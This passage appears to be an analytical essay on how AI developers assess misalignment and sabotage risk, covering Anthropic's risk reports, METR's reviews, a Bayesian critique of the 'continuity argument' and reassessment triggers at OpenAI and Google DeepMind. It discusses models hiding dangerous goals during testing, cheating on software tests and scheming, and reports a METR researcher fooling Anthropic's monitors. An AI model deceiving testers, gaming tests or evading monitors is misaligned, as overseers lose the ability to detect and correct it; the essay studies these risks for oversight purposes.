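It is hard to say how much the risk rose, because Anthropic did not attach probabilities to these words and said in the pilot that it could not reach a consensus on a precise estimate. What it was rating also changed. The February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations, but the April definition excluded "honest mistakes". The assessment concerned catastrophic outcomes in February and "significantly harmful" ones in April. The number of specific pathways fell from nine in the pilot to eight in February and six in April. The February list no longer included leaks that damage the developer, which had been the hardest pathway to rule out in the pilot, though Anthropic had also considered it the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

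Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more elaborate structure. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others deal separately with misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive. This is better than a single judgement about dangerous goals, because a successor may inherit one of these problems and not another, and because safeguards that limit occasional misconduct may fail against a model that misbehaves everywhere.

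A trigger is useful only if people can agree on when it has been met. The August report updated Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to confidential data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That disagreement matters even when the risk is low, because an early warning is meant to prompt preparation before the risk becomes high.

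Disclosure matters too, because outsiders can't tell whether a model falls within an argument's stated scope without the relevant facts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of information in August that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, presents alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment. This lets reviewers concentrate on what is new, but they need the earlier assessment to know the total risk. The baseline also shifts with each model, so reviewers could miss a series of small increases. Anthropic could avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier model whose risk it has assessed in full.

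### The continuity argument

Throughout these reports, Anthropic has argued that good experience with earlier models supports trust in the next one. In the pilot, the earlier model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the public had used very widely. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous objectives in it and found no sign of a serious attempt at sabotage. Sonnet 3.7 was also poor at subtle scheming when researchers tried to elicit it. Because Opus 4 differed from it only moderately, Anthropic inferred that Opus 4 was unlikely to scheme well enough to evade every safeguard undetected.

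Sonnet 3.7's behaviour had not changed in any major way between testing and public use, either. Problems that users noticed, such as code that cheated on software tests, had generally appeared in Anthropic's own tests first. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behaved well only during testing, at least some of them should have behaved differently after release. Anthropic took the absence of such changes as modest evidence that Opus 4, which was trained similarly, was not deceiving its testers.

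The argument depends on the chance that a dangerous model would have given itself away. Let b be the probability, before anyone observes an earlier model, that it has dangerous goals, and let d be the chance that it would show signs of them if it did. If nobody sees any signs, the probability falls to

b(1−d) / [b(1−d) + 1 − b]

Suppose b, the prior probability that the earlier model is dangerous, is 10 per cent. If a dangerous model would show signs 90 per cent of the time, a clean record reduces the probability to 1.1 per cent. If it would show signs only half the time, the probability falls to 5.3 per cent. If it could always hide, the probability stays at 10 per cent. The probability for the next model must also include doubt about whether it is similar to the earlier one, and no amount of experience with the earlier model can remove that doubt.

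There have also been few models to learn from. Suppose each training run independently has the same unknown chance of producing a dangerous model, people always detect a dangerous model, and every value of that chance seemed equally likely at the start. After n clean models, the probability that the next is dangerous is 1/(n+2), so after five it is one in seven. Billions of conversations with those five models would not change this figure, because the models still come from only five training runs. The starting assumption is pessimistic, and Anthropic has other evidence, but a short series of good models can't by itself justify calling the risk "very low".

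In October, three METR researchers examined the August assessment of misalignment and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

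This kind of review can test whether the conclusion follows from the written evidence. It is less able to test whether two models are alike, because the company selects and summarises the relevant training records and comparisons. METR's earlier objection to the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 depended on confidential details of that kind. A light review of the August report therefore supports the continuity argument less than it supports the report's reasoning as a whole.

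#### A sudden jump in ability

In April, Anthropic said the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It therefore gave the continuity argument less weight, but kept it because the aspects of development that matter most for alignment had changed less. This reasoning is sensible if goals come mainly from the training method, though it is less convincing if greater ability lets a model act on a tendency that its predecessors also had but weren't capable enough to act on.

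Evidence from Anthropic's deliberate attempts to create misaligned models also becomes less applicable as newer models become more capable. The experiments used models at the level of Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic said that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limited its confidence that the results would carry over.

A capable model might also decide to behave well for months after release because it could not risk discovery. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could follow such a strategy without earlier failures revealing it. That reassurance no longer applies once a model can do so, and from then on each clean record would also be weaker evidence about the next model, because d would have fallen.

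The value of d also depends on monitoring. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes and brainstorming, so it concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. A new model that could do the same planning without readable notes would not have that disadvantage. The pilot's condition about reasoning outside readable text covers this case well.

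#### A fault that every model shares

Comparing a model with its predecessor cannot reveal a fault that both have. For example, METR's questions brought to light that Anthropic's training had probably discouraged both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. The models' similarity, which was supposed to be reassuring, meant that the same problem could distort the evidence about both.

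Anthropic also used its own models as evaluators. Sonnet 3.7 conducted or scored parts of the Opus 4 audit, sometimes alone, and the software monitoring employees' use of Anthropic's coding agent usually ran on the same model as the agent. People spent dozens of hours reviewing the evaluators' work for Anthropic, which also found that a model monitoring itself caught invented attacks about as well as a weaker model did. These checks are useful, but a tendency shared by the whole model family could still affect both the evaluator and the model it evaluates. A shared fault can also be in the testing, as when one partner's faulty test environments led to four incidents.

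The August report gives three other reasons to believe that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. How much these add depends on how independent they are. Suppose the probability of such misalignment starts at 20 per cent, and each of the four kinds of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. But if they all rely on the same imperfect ability to recognise misbehaviour, together they may be worth little more than one, which would leave the probability at nearly 8 per cent.

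An outside group can reduce this problem by using evaluators from another developer, or by planting a fault in one generation and checking whether the usual methods find it in the next. Planting a fault would also let the group measure how quickly d falls as models improve.

### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind reassess

Developers also need a rule for when to run new evaluations, even without a full safety case. The leading companies' early policies based this rule on multiples of effective compute, and two also counted progress in fine-tuning.

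| Developer | Early trigger | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular evaluation of the most powerful models, and of any that may show an exceptional increase in ability (2025) |
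| Anthropic | A fourfold increase, or six months of fine-tuning and related progress (2024) | A company-wide report every three to six months, with assessments of new models in between (2026) |

These numbers could lead to very different amounts of testing. If a developer's effective compute grew 24-fold in small steps, a twofold rule would call for four new evaluations, a fourfold rule for two and a sixfold rule for one. None of the companies had published evidence that old results stop applying at its chosen multiple. Effective compute is also a poor guide to changes such as Haiku 4.5's awareness of testing.

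OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closest to a scope condition, because whether it applies depends on whether an existing report already addresses the new risk. It covers new frontier models, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights. A company that looked only for new models would miss that last case. The framework's "plausible chance" test is a weakness, because OpenAI has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding how thoroughly to test them.

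Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focuses more on the most powerful models and on exceptional increases in capability. This directs effort to where new dangers are most likely to appear first. It offers less protection against a moderately capable model whose behaviour has changed, or against several ordinary increases that add up, unless regular evaluations are frequent enough to detect them.

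Anthropic reports on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a change, but how often it should report depends on how fast AI progresses. At the pace METR measured, time horizons more than triple in six months, so regular reports need to be supplemented with interim assessments like the one for Mythos Preview.

Whether a new model gets its own system card can depend on how the company classifies it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it did not publish a separate system card and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been accurate, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But outsiders had no list of conditions like the one Anthropic later published for Opus 4, so they could not check which earlier assessment was supposed to cover GPT-4.1 or whether it did.
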